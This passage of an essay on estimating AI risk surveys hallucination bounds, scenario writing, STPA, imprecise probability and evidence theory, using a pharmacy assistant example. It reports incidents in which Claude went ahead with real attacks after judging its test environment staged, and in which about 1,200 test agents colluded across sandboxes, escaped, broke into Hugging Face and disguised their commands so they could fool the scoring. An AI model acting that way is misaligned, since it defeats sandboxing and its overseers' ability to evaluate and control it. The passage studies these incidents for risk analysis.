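The estimator is on firmer ground when the cases are facts in a body of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used it to calculate a minimum rate of hallucination for certain language models. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It applies to models that are calibrated in a particular sense: the probability with which they generate statements matches how often such statements occur in real text. The argument has three steps:

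1. The share of facts that appear once in the training text is a good estimate of how often new text will contain a fact that the training text lacks.
2. A calibrated model produces statements that were not in its training text about as often as real text does.
3. The model can't tell which of these new statements are true. Since there are far more false possibilities than true ones, nearly all the new statements it produces are false.

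With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, this gives

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7 ÷ √n

where n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once. A calibrated model would then make up about half of its statements about lunches. References to published articles usually appear many times, so the bound gives no reason for a model to invent them. When models do so, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

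The proof assumes that the training documents are independent and free of errors, and that each contains at most one such fact. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, and that none of them is far more common in real text than the others. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that without an assumption like the last one, an error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound is uninformative. The assumption of error-free text matters less, because errors in the training text would normally make a model hallucinate more.

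In a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their example is birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model, meaning one that has had only its initial training on text, to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The new bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

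N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate is the share of those examples whose question appears only once with a real answer. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.5%. With 100 million examples, the third term is 1.5% and the bound is 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With one million examples, the bound drops below 8%. The 2023 formula is useless for birthdays because 300 ÷ 364 is already 82%.

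A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The same is true of a program that looks up a fixed set of answers and declines everything else. The bound doesn't apply to either because both are badly calibrated in this sense, so neither paper shows that an assistant has to hallucinate. Base models tend to be well calibrated because their training rewards matching the frequencies of real text, but later training changes this. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

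The pharmacy's assistant has had such later training and can search a leaflet database, so the owner can't use the bound as a minimum for her own rate. She can still use it to decide what to test. The assistant is more likely to invent a child's dose for a medicine if the correct dose appears in only one obscure document than if the medicine is a common one for fever, so her pilot should include some rarely used medicines.

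### Writing scenarios and pricing them

For harms that have left no records, Carpenter and colleagues propose lengthening the list on purpose. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that, in their phrase, God alone knows. Their procedure tries to get people to imagine catastrophes before they happen:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, with its place, time, people and sequence of events.
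2. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters also update their figures for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the expected losses from imagined and observed events.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

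In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The detail helps people see where they could interrupt the plot, for instance when the terrorist questions the AI or looks for a laboratory.

A separate team of underwriters, not the writers, estimates how likely each story is. The underwriters can decide that a frightening story would almost never happen, even if its writer was carried away by it. But if they share the writer's alarm, one exaggerated story could push the total risk estimate past the point at which a regulator would ban a product. Carpenter and colleagues find that this is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other stories to balance it.

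They also build a mathematical model of the exercise's benefit. In it, the expected annual loss from an event is its frequency times its average damage. Suppose the owner's staff write two stories. In one, the vendor's new model confuses pounds with kilograms. An insurance broker expects this once in 20 years at a cost of €50,000, or €2,500 a year. In the other, the vendor sells customers' questions to an insurer, which the broker expects once in 50 years at a cost of €200,000, or €4,000 a year. If the owner had a 30% chance of thinking of each event without the exercise, her estimate of expected losses would on average have left out 70% of the combined €6,500, or €4,550 a year.

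In the model, someone who skips the exercise also underestimates how much losses vary. The model also implies that the exercise helps most in its early rounds and where people would otherwise be slow to notice new hazards. An agency should continue as long as the expected benefit of another story exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the €4,550 is the gap between the owner's estimate and the broker's, and the broker may be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the damage estimates but assume the errors average out to zero. If the broker's figures were three times too high, the owner would be closer to the truth without them.

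The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently and that nobody forgets a story. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often come in clusters after someone discovers a new method. They add that a misaligned AI system might choose harms that people have not yet imagined, which would be a reason to keep some stories secret. Unimagined catastrophes never receive a probability estimate, and an analyst who has estimated probabilities for a hundred stories may become overconfident about the rest.

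*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) urges the US government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks that it already runs for terrorism insurance. In one terrorism scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. and spreads radioactive caesium to the north-east. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, the lost business and the injury claims from workers, but not how likely the bomb is. The exercise is therefore a good precedent for estimating the damage from an imagined catastrophe, but not for the harder task of estimating how often it would happen.

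Two teams working separately can also roughly estimate how many hazards they have both missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and the other lists 25, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of all hazards, there are 50, and the combined list of 35 leaves out 15. But the real total is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same things.

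### Looking for unsafe control

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) gives a team a more methodical way to find accidents worth writing about. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even if nothing breaks. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes it as similar to a fault tree but able to cover more scenarios, including harmful interactions between parts that have not failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI in four stages:

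1. Decide which losses to avoid and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents.
3. For each action that a controller can take, ask how it could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause the unsafe action.

To describe an unsafe action fully, *From Silos to Systems* (2024) requires the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. At the pharmacy, staff control the assistant partly by holding back its answers for review. This can go wrong in several ways:

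| What goes wrong | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Staff don't act | The screen doesn't show that the patient is a child, so nobody holds back a dangerous dose |
| Staff act when they shouldn't | They hold back a correct answer telling a parent to call an ambulance |
| Staff act at the wrong time | They hold back a dangerous answer after the parent has read it |
| Staff act for too short a time | They stop reviewing answers about children in February, a month before the vendor changes the model |

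*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that timing and duration may be especially hard to manage with AI, because it can act much faster than the people controlling it. The paper also notes that an accident can happen even when every component in the control loop is working properly.

Anthropic's three incidents came close to this. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but one wrong setting had left the connection on. Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, IST reports, it reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then decided the environment was staged and went ahead. A list of component failures might include the wrong setting, but an analyst using STPA would also ask what the agent would do if it were wrong about its surroundings.

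STPA doesn't give probabilities, and it covers only what is in the diagram. If the owner draws the vendor as a controller of the assistant, she will ask what happens if the vendor replaces the model without telling her, as she would in a search by aspects. But the method has no step that would alert her if she left the vendor out.

### Allowing for error in the analysis

However long the list, the analysis built on it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the condition that the calculation and the argument behind it are sound. The overall probability of a harm X is

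P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a vendor's model gives a one in a million chance that its dose filter will let through a fatal error this year. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is unsound, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If engineers refined the model until it gave one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

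To estimate how often risk analyses are unsound, Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other fields. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst gets a simple calculation wrong.

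Correct arithmetic can still rest on a bad model or theory. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His physics did not include radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered.

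Ord and colleagues' main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a kind of matter that would consume the planet. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound, far larger than the calculated risk.

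The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers found a gap in the safety argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. When the researchers corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. Experts can therefore miss a flaw in an important safety argument, though such a flaw doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

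The hardest number to supply is the risk if the analysis is unsound. In the dose-filter example, the total depends heavily on it:

| Risk if the analysis is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million |

This resembles the problem of finding a likelihood for the catch-all. A sensible starting point is the risk one would have assumed without the analysis. For a filter against dangerous doses, this could easily be 1 in 100 or more, while for dropping a pencil it is practically zero. Ord and colleagues use the pencil to answer the objection that their argument would forbid every action. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to.

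Another objection is that errors can go either way, so the owner's estimate of 0.056 severe injuries a year could be too high as well as too low. But when a calculated risk is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that they are wrong to add the allowance. In another of their examples, it raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that adding it was a mistake, the risk would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

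An independent second argument reduces the allowance. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would quickly decay. They added that any long-lived ones would probably carry an electric charge, and that any danger from charged black holes would already have shown up in those made by cosmic rays. Even long-lived, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The owner can likewise combine the vendor's filter with a rule that a pharmacist must approve every child's dose. If the two have different weaknesses, a mistake in the analysis of the filter matters much less.

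### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how the agents, working under reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to the internet. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments communicated this way, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

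Published work had already named most elements of the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discussed an agent that had planned to cheat on a test. Other researchers had listed collusion between AI agents as a risk. In February 2026, IST published a list of warning signs that included deception and "unauthorized resource acquisition", and it has since classed the break-in as the second of these. A month before the incident, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an STPA study, required that safeguards always match a deployed model's actual capabilities.

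The combination still surprised people who knew the field well. Cotra (2026) writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that when she joined the independent investigation, she assumed a few agents had escaped separately to steal the answers to their tasks. She found that hundreds had worked together, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Some had also disguised the commands they were running.

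Whether anyone had listed this hazard depends on how broad the categories are, as does the Good–Turing estimate. "Unauthorised access by an AI agent" was on the lists, but "hundreds of isolated agents find a way to cooperate and attack another company to learn about their test" would have been a new entry. The broad label is easier to get right but gives an engineer little idea of what to fix, and labels such as "deception" are so broad that they will fit many future incidents too.

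OpenAI also had more specific evidence than any published list provided. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. IST notes that earlier models had met the same weakness in the environment and given up. A risk estimate based on those models' behaviour would no longer have applied.

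## Ranges, belief and plausibility in place of one number

When evidence is thin, an analyst can give a range instead of a single probability. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. The evaluator considers inaccurate information at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one. There are several mathematical theories for reasoning with such ranges, but most still start from a list of possible outcomes.

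### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability represents a person's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise probability for every event and obeys the sum rule, but the members disagree where the evidence leaves room for it. The lowest probability that any member gives an event is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. Because each member's probabilities for A and not-A sum to one,

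upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made the theory well known, interpreted the two values as prices for a ticket that pays one euro if the event happens. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would sell one for. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell.

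Before the pilot, the owner's committee agrees on 1.2% for adults but allows any rate for children, so her probability that the next answer is false runs from 0.96% to 21%. She would buy the ticket for up to about 1 cent and sell it for 21 cents or more. If, after the pilot, she keeps only the members whose rate for children lies within the 95% interval, 3.5% to 15%, she would buy for up to 1.7 cents and sell for 4 cents or more. Keeping only those members is her decision, and the true rate could still lie outside the interval.

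The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a person may refuse a bet for many reasons, so a pair of prices reveals less about their opinion than a single price they consider fair. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replies, in effect, that someone forced to name 0.8 may have no reason for choosing it.

Ranges also help when the individual probabilities are known but the connection between them isn't. If A has probability p and B has probability q, then

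max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

In the owner's event tree, there was a 10% chance that no pharmacist would correct a dangerous answer and a 50% chance that the parent would follow it. The chance of both is therefore between 0% and 10%, which gives between 0 and 0.08 severe injuries a year. Her estimates of 0.040 and 0.056 fall in this range, and each required an assumption about how the two steps were related.

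A set can also preserve the differing opinions of a group. The three pharmacists put the chance of severe injury at 0.5%, 5% and 20%. In the version of the tree that allows for busy hours, these figures give between 0.006 and 0.22 severe injuries a year. Averaging them would hide that disagreement. Averaging can also make events look related when every expert considers them independent. Suppose two experts agree that whether a model develops a dangerous ability is independent of whether a thief steals it. One expert gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The averages are 50% for each event and 28% for both together, but if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 25%.

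The main drawback of ranges is that they are harder to score. A forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, but the answer is useless. Scoring single probabilities by squared error rewards forecasters for stating what they really think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no single-number score can reward ranges in quite the same way.

### When evidence fails to narrow a range

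It seems natural for someone who knows nothing to start with a range of 0% to 100%. Unfortunately, such a person may never learn anything. Take the five false answers that the staff found in 100, which were 17 times as probable if children's questions were the cause as if it was bad luck. With only those two explanations, a committee member who starts with a probability of p for "children" ends with

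17p ÷ (17p + 1 − p)

Applied to the lowest and highest members, this gives:

| Range for "children" before the check | Range after it |
|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 65% to 99% |
| 1% to 99% | 15% to 99.9% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

A member who starts at 0% or 100% stays there, and the members in between still fill the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It did not concern Walley, who thought a range of 0% to 100% was too trivial an opinion to be useful in practice. He recommended starting with a range almost that wide. But the table shows that ranges fitting that description can be very different, and the evidence gives the owner no basis for choosing whether to start from 1% or 10%.

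Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is general for people who want the set to contain every probability compatible with their evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise opinions avoids it. Another proposal is to remove from the set any probability function that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. Learning then means removing bad predictors as well as updating good ones, though someone has to decide how bad a prediction must be to justify removal.

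### When evidence widens a range

New evidence can also widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the vendor adds a second AI model that labels each answer about an adult "safe" or "suspect". The owner takes 1.2% as the exact rate of false answers but doesn't know how accurate the labels are. They could be right anywhere from 40% to 99% of the time, for true and false answers alike. By Bayes' theorem, an answer labelled "suspect" has a 0.8% to 55% chance of being false, and one labelled "safe" has a 0.01% to 1.8% chance. Whichever label she sees, her exact 1.2% becomes a range that includes 1.2%.

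The philosopher Roger White gives an extreme example. A friend paints over the markings on a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. The friend then chooses a statement about which you know nothing and writes it on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the statement face up. The coin has therefore landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your probability for heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up. White argues that if you know today what you will think tomorrow, whatever you learn in between, you should think it already.

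Defenders reply that each committee member has behaved sensibly. A member who was sure of the statement should now be sure of heads, and a member who was sure it was false should be sure of tails. The members already disagreed about the statement, and the toss makes them disagree about the coin too. If the negation lands face up instead, the range is the same, but each member holds the opposite view about heads. A range summarizes the set and loses information that may matter later.

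*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows that whether dilation occurs depends on the updating rule, and links the choice of rule to assumptions about how the information came to be missing. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies rules that can narrow a range instead. *Comparative Opinion Loss*, by Eva and Stern, finds similar effects in a much broader class of theories, so giving up imprecise probability would not necessarily remove the problem. In practice, the owner shouldn't judge how much testing a vendor has done by the width of its range.

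### A range for "something else"

Imprecise probability still needs a complete list of possible states, because every committee member gives a fixed set of states a total probability of one. But it makes the catch-all easier to use. When the owner gave "something else" a prior of 10%, she couldn't say how probable the five false answers would be if it were true. She can now allow every value from 0% to 100% for that probability and report that "children" has a probability between 31% and 94%.

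That range still depends on the 10%. If "something else" could have a prior of up to 50%, with the rest divided equally between the other two explanations, the range for "children" would be 5% to 94%. If it could have a prior of up to 100%, the lower end would fall to zero. With a range, the owner doesn't have to invent a likelihood for hazards she hasn't imagined, but she needs some limit on their prior probability to reach a useful conclusion.

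### Belief and plausibility

Lohn recommends a different framework for AI risk, evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. An analyst distributes a total weight of one over sets of outcomes, and can give weight to a set without dividing it among the outcomes inside. Then

belief in A = total weight on sets that lie entirely within A

plausibility of A = total weight on sets that overlap A = 1 − belief in not-A

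Lohn's die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three hidden sides, so the weights are 1/6 on "star", 2/6 on "blank" and 3/6 on "star or blank". Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have one too.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet of evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance. The triplet for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Before the pilot, the owner's triplet for "the next answer is false" is [0.0096, 0.7904, 0.2], because she has no evidence about the answers to the 20% of questions that concern children. Her belief is 0.96% and the plausibility is 21%, the same as her lower and upper probabilities.

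The two theories differ more when the evidence comes from people. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard. This gives 80% belief in Mustard's guilt but none in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right person. The remaining 20% is ignorance. The partly reliable witness is also one of the main models for interpreting a belief in Shafer's own account of the theory (Shafer, 1992).

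### Combining two experts

Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in an AI catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what the other 85% and 80% mean. If they are evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and one combines them by multiplying weights:

- Both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- In conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

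Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.29), or 0.042. No ignorance is left, so plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 0.03 but plausibility rises to 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

The remainder could also be ignorance, or the analyst could decide that each expert is only 30% reliable. In the second case, one multiplies the evidence for and against by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The results vary widely:

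| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

All five rows start from the same two statements. An analyst who has only those statements can choose a belief anywhere from 3% to 32% by interpreting them differently, so the experts need to provide their own triplets.

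Lohn also uses triplets to show what a single probability can leave out. In the 2023 forecasting project, the sceptical group put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. In his example, the sceptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same belief in catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't say that the groups thought this, and their explanations suggest that their beliefs differed too.

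### Testing the brief's arithmetic

To get from a triplet to a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for by the evidence for and against:

p = C ÷ (C + N)

C is the evidence for catastrophe and N is the evidence against it. The formula gives 1/3 for the die, which seems reasonable, but it leaves out ignorance. If an expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and counts the rest as ignorance, the triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85] and the probability is 0.15 ÷ 0.15, or 100%. If an expert has no evidence either way, the result is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

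One alternative splits the ignorance evenly between "star" and "blank", which gives a star a probability of 1/6 + 3/12, or 5/12. Cobb and Shenoy defend another, which divides the plausibility of a star by the sum of the plausibilities of "star" and "blank". The result is (4/6) ÷ (4/6 + 5/6), or 4/9. The same knowledge about the die therefore gives a star a probability of 33%, 42% or 44%, depending on the method.

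The choice matters much more for the two groups of forecasters. With an even split, Lohn's triplets give 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, so the 250-fold gap shrinks to twofold. The two groups can still hold equal belief and give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, but the triplets have to change, for example to [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. The sceptics would then be claiming almost no ignorance about AI catastrophe, whereas in Lohn's version they can give 0.1% while admitting that half of what matters is unknown.

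Splitting probability evenly among outcomes has its own problem, because the result depends on how finely one divides them. Someone who knows nothing about the risk would give catastrophe 50% if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 67% if the list is "extinction", "permanent collapse" and "neither", since two of those three outcomes are catastrophes.

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If ten experts each assign 20% belief to the same outcome and leave the other 80% uncommitted, both rules give a combined belief of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That may be right if each expert made a separate discovery, but it is far too high if all ten read the same article, and AI researchers share much of their evidence.

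The 0.042 depends on another assumption. As Lohn notes, Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, but only if both experts started from 50%. In that case, each found evidence against catastrophe, and combining their evidence lowers the probability further. If both had started from 10%, their estimates of 15% and 20% would reflect evidence for catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 28%.

For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each weight across experts and rescales the results to sum to one. Pooling the two experts with 30% reliability this way would give [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. For probabilities of a single event, logarithmic pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

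Logarithmic pooling has a property called external Bayesianity: if everyone agrees how strongly new evidence supports each outcome, a group gets the same answer whether it pools its opinions before or after updating on that evidence. Lohn says that logarithmic pooling has this property, but he incorrectly defines it as the order of combining experts not mattering. Suppose two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 50%, then learn something ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If they average first, they get 25.5%, which rises to 77% after updating. If they update first, they reach 9% and 91%, which average 50%. Logarithmic pooling gives 50% either way. Lohn's example doesn't distinguish the two methods, because plain averaging also gives the same result for both of the orders he describes.

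These problems affect the calculations more than they affect the brief's main proposal, which is to ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Lohn accepts that people may be worse at stating beliefs than probabilities because they have had less practice. He argues that the aim is to communicate risk better, and asking the two questions can do that even if nobody combines the answers.

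### Zadeh's doctors and Pearl's sandwich

Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxes, citing Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through the best-known one. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

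*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) replies that Dempster's rule is meant for fully reliable sources. If each doctor really can rule out the other's diagnosis, only the tumour is left, and multiplying the probabilities would give the same result. An analyst who doubts the doctors should discount their evidence before combining it. If each is 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives 47% belief in meningitis, 47% in concussion and 1% in a tumour, with 5% ignorance. Discounting therefore avoids the paradox, but the result depends on the reliability figure, which has to come from outside the theory.

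Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped develop Bayesian networks, raised a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990). He argues that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, when people usually want the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know whether a part is faulty, and may have little use for the probability that the evidence proves it.

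In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning. In evidence theory, his belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If he learns the filling, his belief rises to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. He could therefore raise his belief by asking about the filling, even though the answer would not change his chance of winning. Pearl warns that someone who acted on such beliefs would waste money on useless information.

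He also shows that the usual encoding of if-then rules gives wrong results. Suppose the owner's evidence supports "if the question is about an adult, the answer is true" with a weight of 98.8%, and "if it is about a child, the answer is true" with a weight of 92%. If she doesn't know who a question is about, she should be at least 92% confident in the answer. The usual encoding requires both rules to hold and multiplies their weights, giving 91%. Splitting children into more age groups would lower the figure further, even though the assistant would be no worse.

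Pearl did see a use for the theory in describing evidence, because people often express partial support for a claim. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants the listener to become more confident in the claim. He thought an analyst should convert such statements into ordinary probabilities before making a decision. His view is a good reason to use Lohn's questions in interviews, but it gives little reason to treat the combined belief as the chance of catastrophe.

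### Possibility theory and probability boxes

Possibility theory gives each outcome a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely possible). At least one outcome must get 1, but the numbers needn't sum to 1. The possibility of an event is the highest number among its outcomes, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility that it doesn't happen. Suppose the owner rates the causes of the next false answer at 1 for an invented fact, 0.7 for an old leaflet and 0.2 for a misread question. The possibility that the cause is something other than an invented fact is 0.7, so the necessity of an invented fact is 0.3.

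When she learns that vendors change their models, she can add this cause at 0.5 without changing the other ratings, whereas with probabilities she had to lower the old figures. But if she rates the new cause at 0.9, the necessity of an invented fact falls to 0.1. Necessities depend on having considered every alternative, so a cause missing from the list can make them wrong even when the possibilities already assigned still hold. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* proposes an extended version of the theory for the case of the two doctors. It avoids the paradox largely by assessing each doctor's evidence separately instead of combining it.

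A probability box puts lower and upper limits on a whole distribution, giving a range for the chance that a quantity exceeds each possible value. Suppose an insurer knows only that claims from pharmacies average €50,000 and never exceed €1 million. The chance that a claim is at least €500,000 is between 0% and 10%, since a higher chance would push the average above €50,000. The chance that it is at least €10,000 is between 4% and 100%. The insurer can calculate these limits without a list of causes, but the average and the maximum have to include claims from hazards that nobody has listed, and past claims may not show how much those hazards would cost.

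### Leaving room for an unlisted outcome

Evidence theory also starts with a fixed list of outcomes, called the frame, and in its standard form it assumes that the truth is on that list. It can represent ignorance only about which of the listed outcomes is true. In Lohn's die example, the analyst doesn't know whether each hidden side has a star or is blank. If one side has a moon, the 3/6 assigned to "star or blank" is wrong, and the analyst had no category for a moon.

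In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, Philippe Smets (1992) drops this assumption and allows an analyst to give weight to the empty set, which contains none of the listed outcomes. Belief in the whole list can then be less than one. He distinguishes this "open world" from the usual closed one.

Suppose the owner asks two people why the assistant gave a false answer, and her list contains only an invented fact and an old leaflet. A pharmacist whom she considers 80% reliable blames an invented fact, and an engineer whom she considers 75% reliable blames an old leaflet. They conflict with a weight of 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6:

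| | Dempster's rule | Smets's open world |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Old leaflet | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Either of these | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Empty set | 0 | 0.6 |

Dempster's rule makes an invented fact look like a fairly good explanation. The 0.6 in the other column is a sign that something is wrong, perhaps with one of the owner's advisers or with the list. Smets interprets such weight as a measure of conflict. He adds that if someone has listed only the possibilities they can imagine, the weight corresponds to the belief they would have given to the ones they missed. The owner can't tell from the number alone whether an adviser is unreliable or a cause is missing, and Smets gives no threshold at which to start looking for a missing cause.

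The list can also be incomplete without producing any conflict. If the pharmacist and the engineer had both blamed an invented fact, the empty set would have had no weight and the owner's belief in that explanation would have been 95%, even if the real cause was the vendor's new model.

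## Verbal scales, risk grades and ratings of the evidence

Many published statements about AI risk give no number or range. Developers call a risk "low" or a disaster "very unlikely", and the owner could also tell her staff that a severe injury is unlikely. Words are quick to read and don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports, but two readers may take the same word to mean very different chances. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be attacked that year. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

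### Words with fixed ranges

An organisation can reduce this confusion by publishing a range for each word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has done so for years, and the US intelligence agencies have had a common standard since 2015:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
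| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
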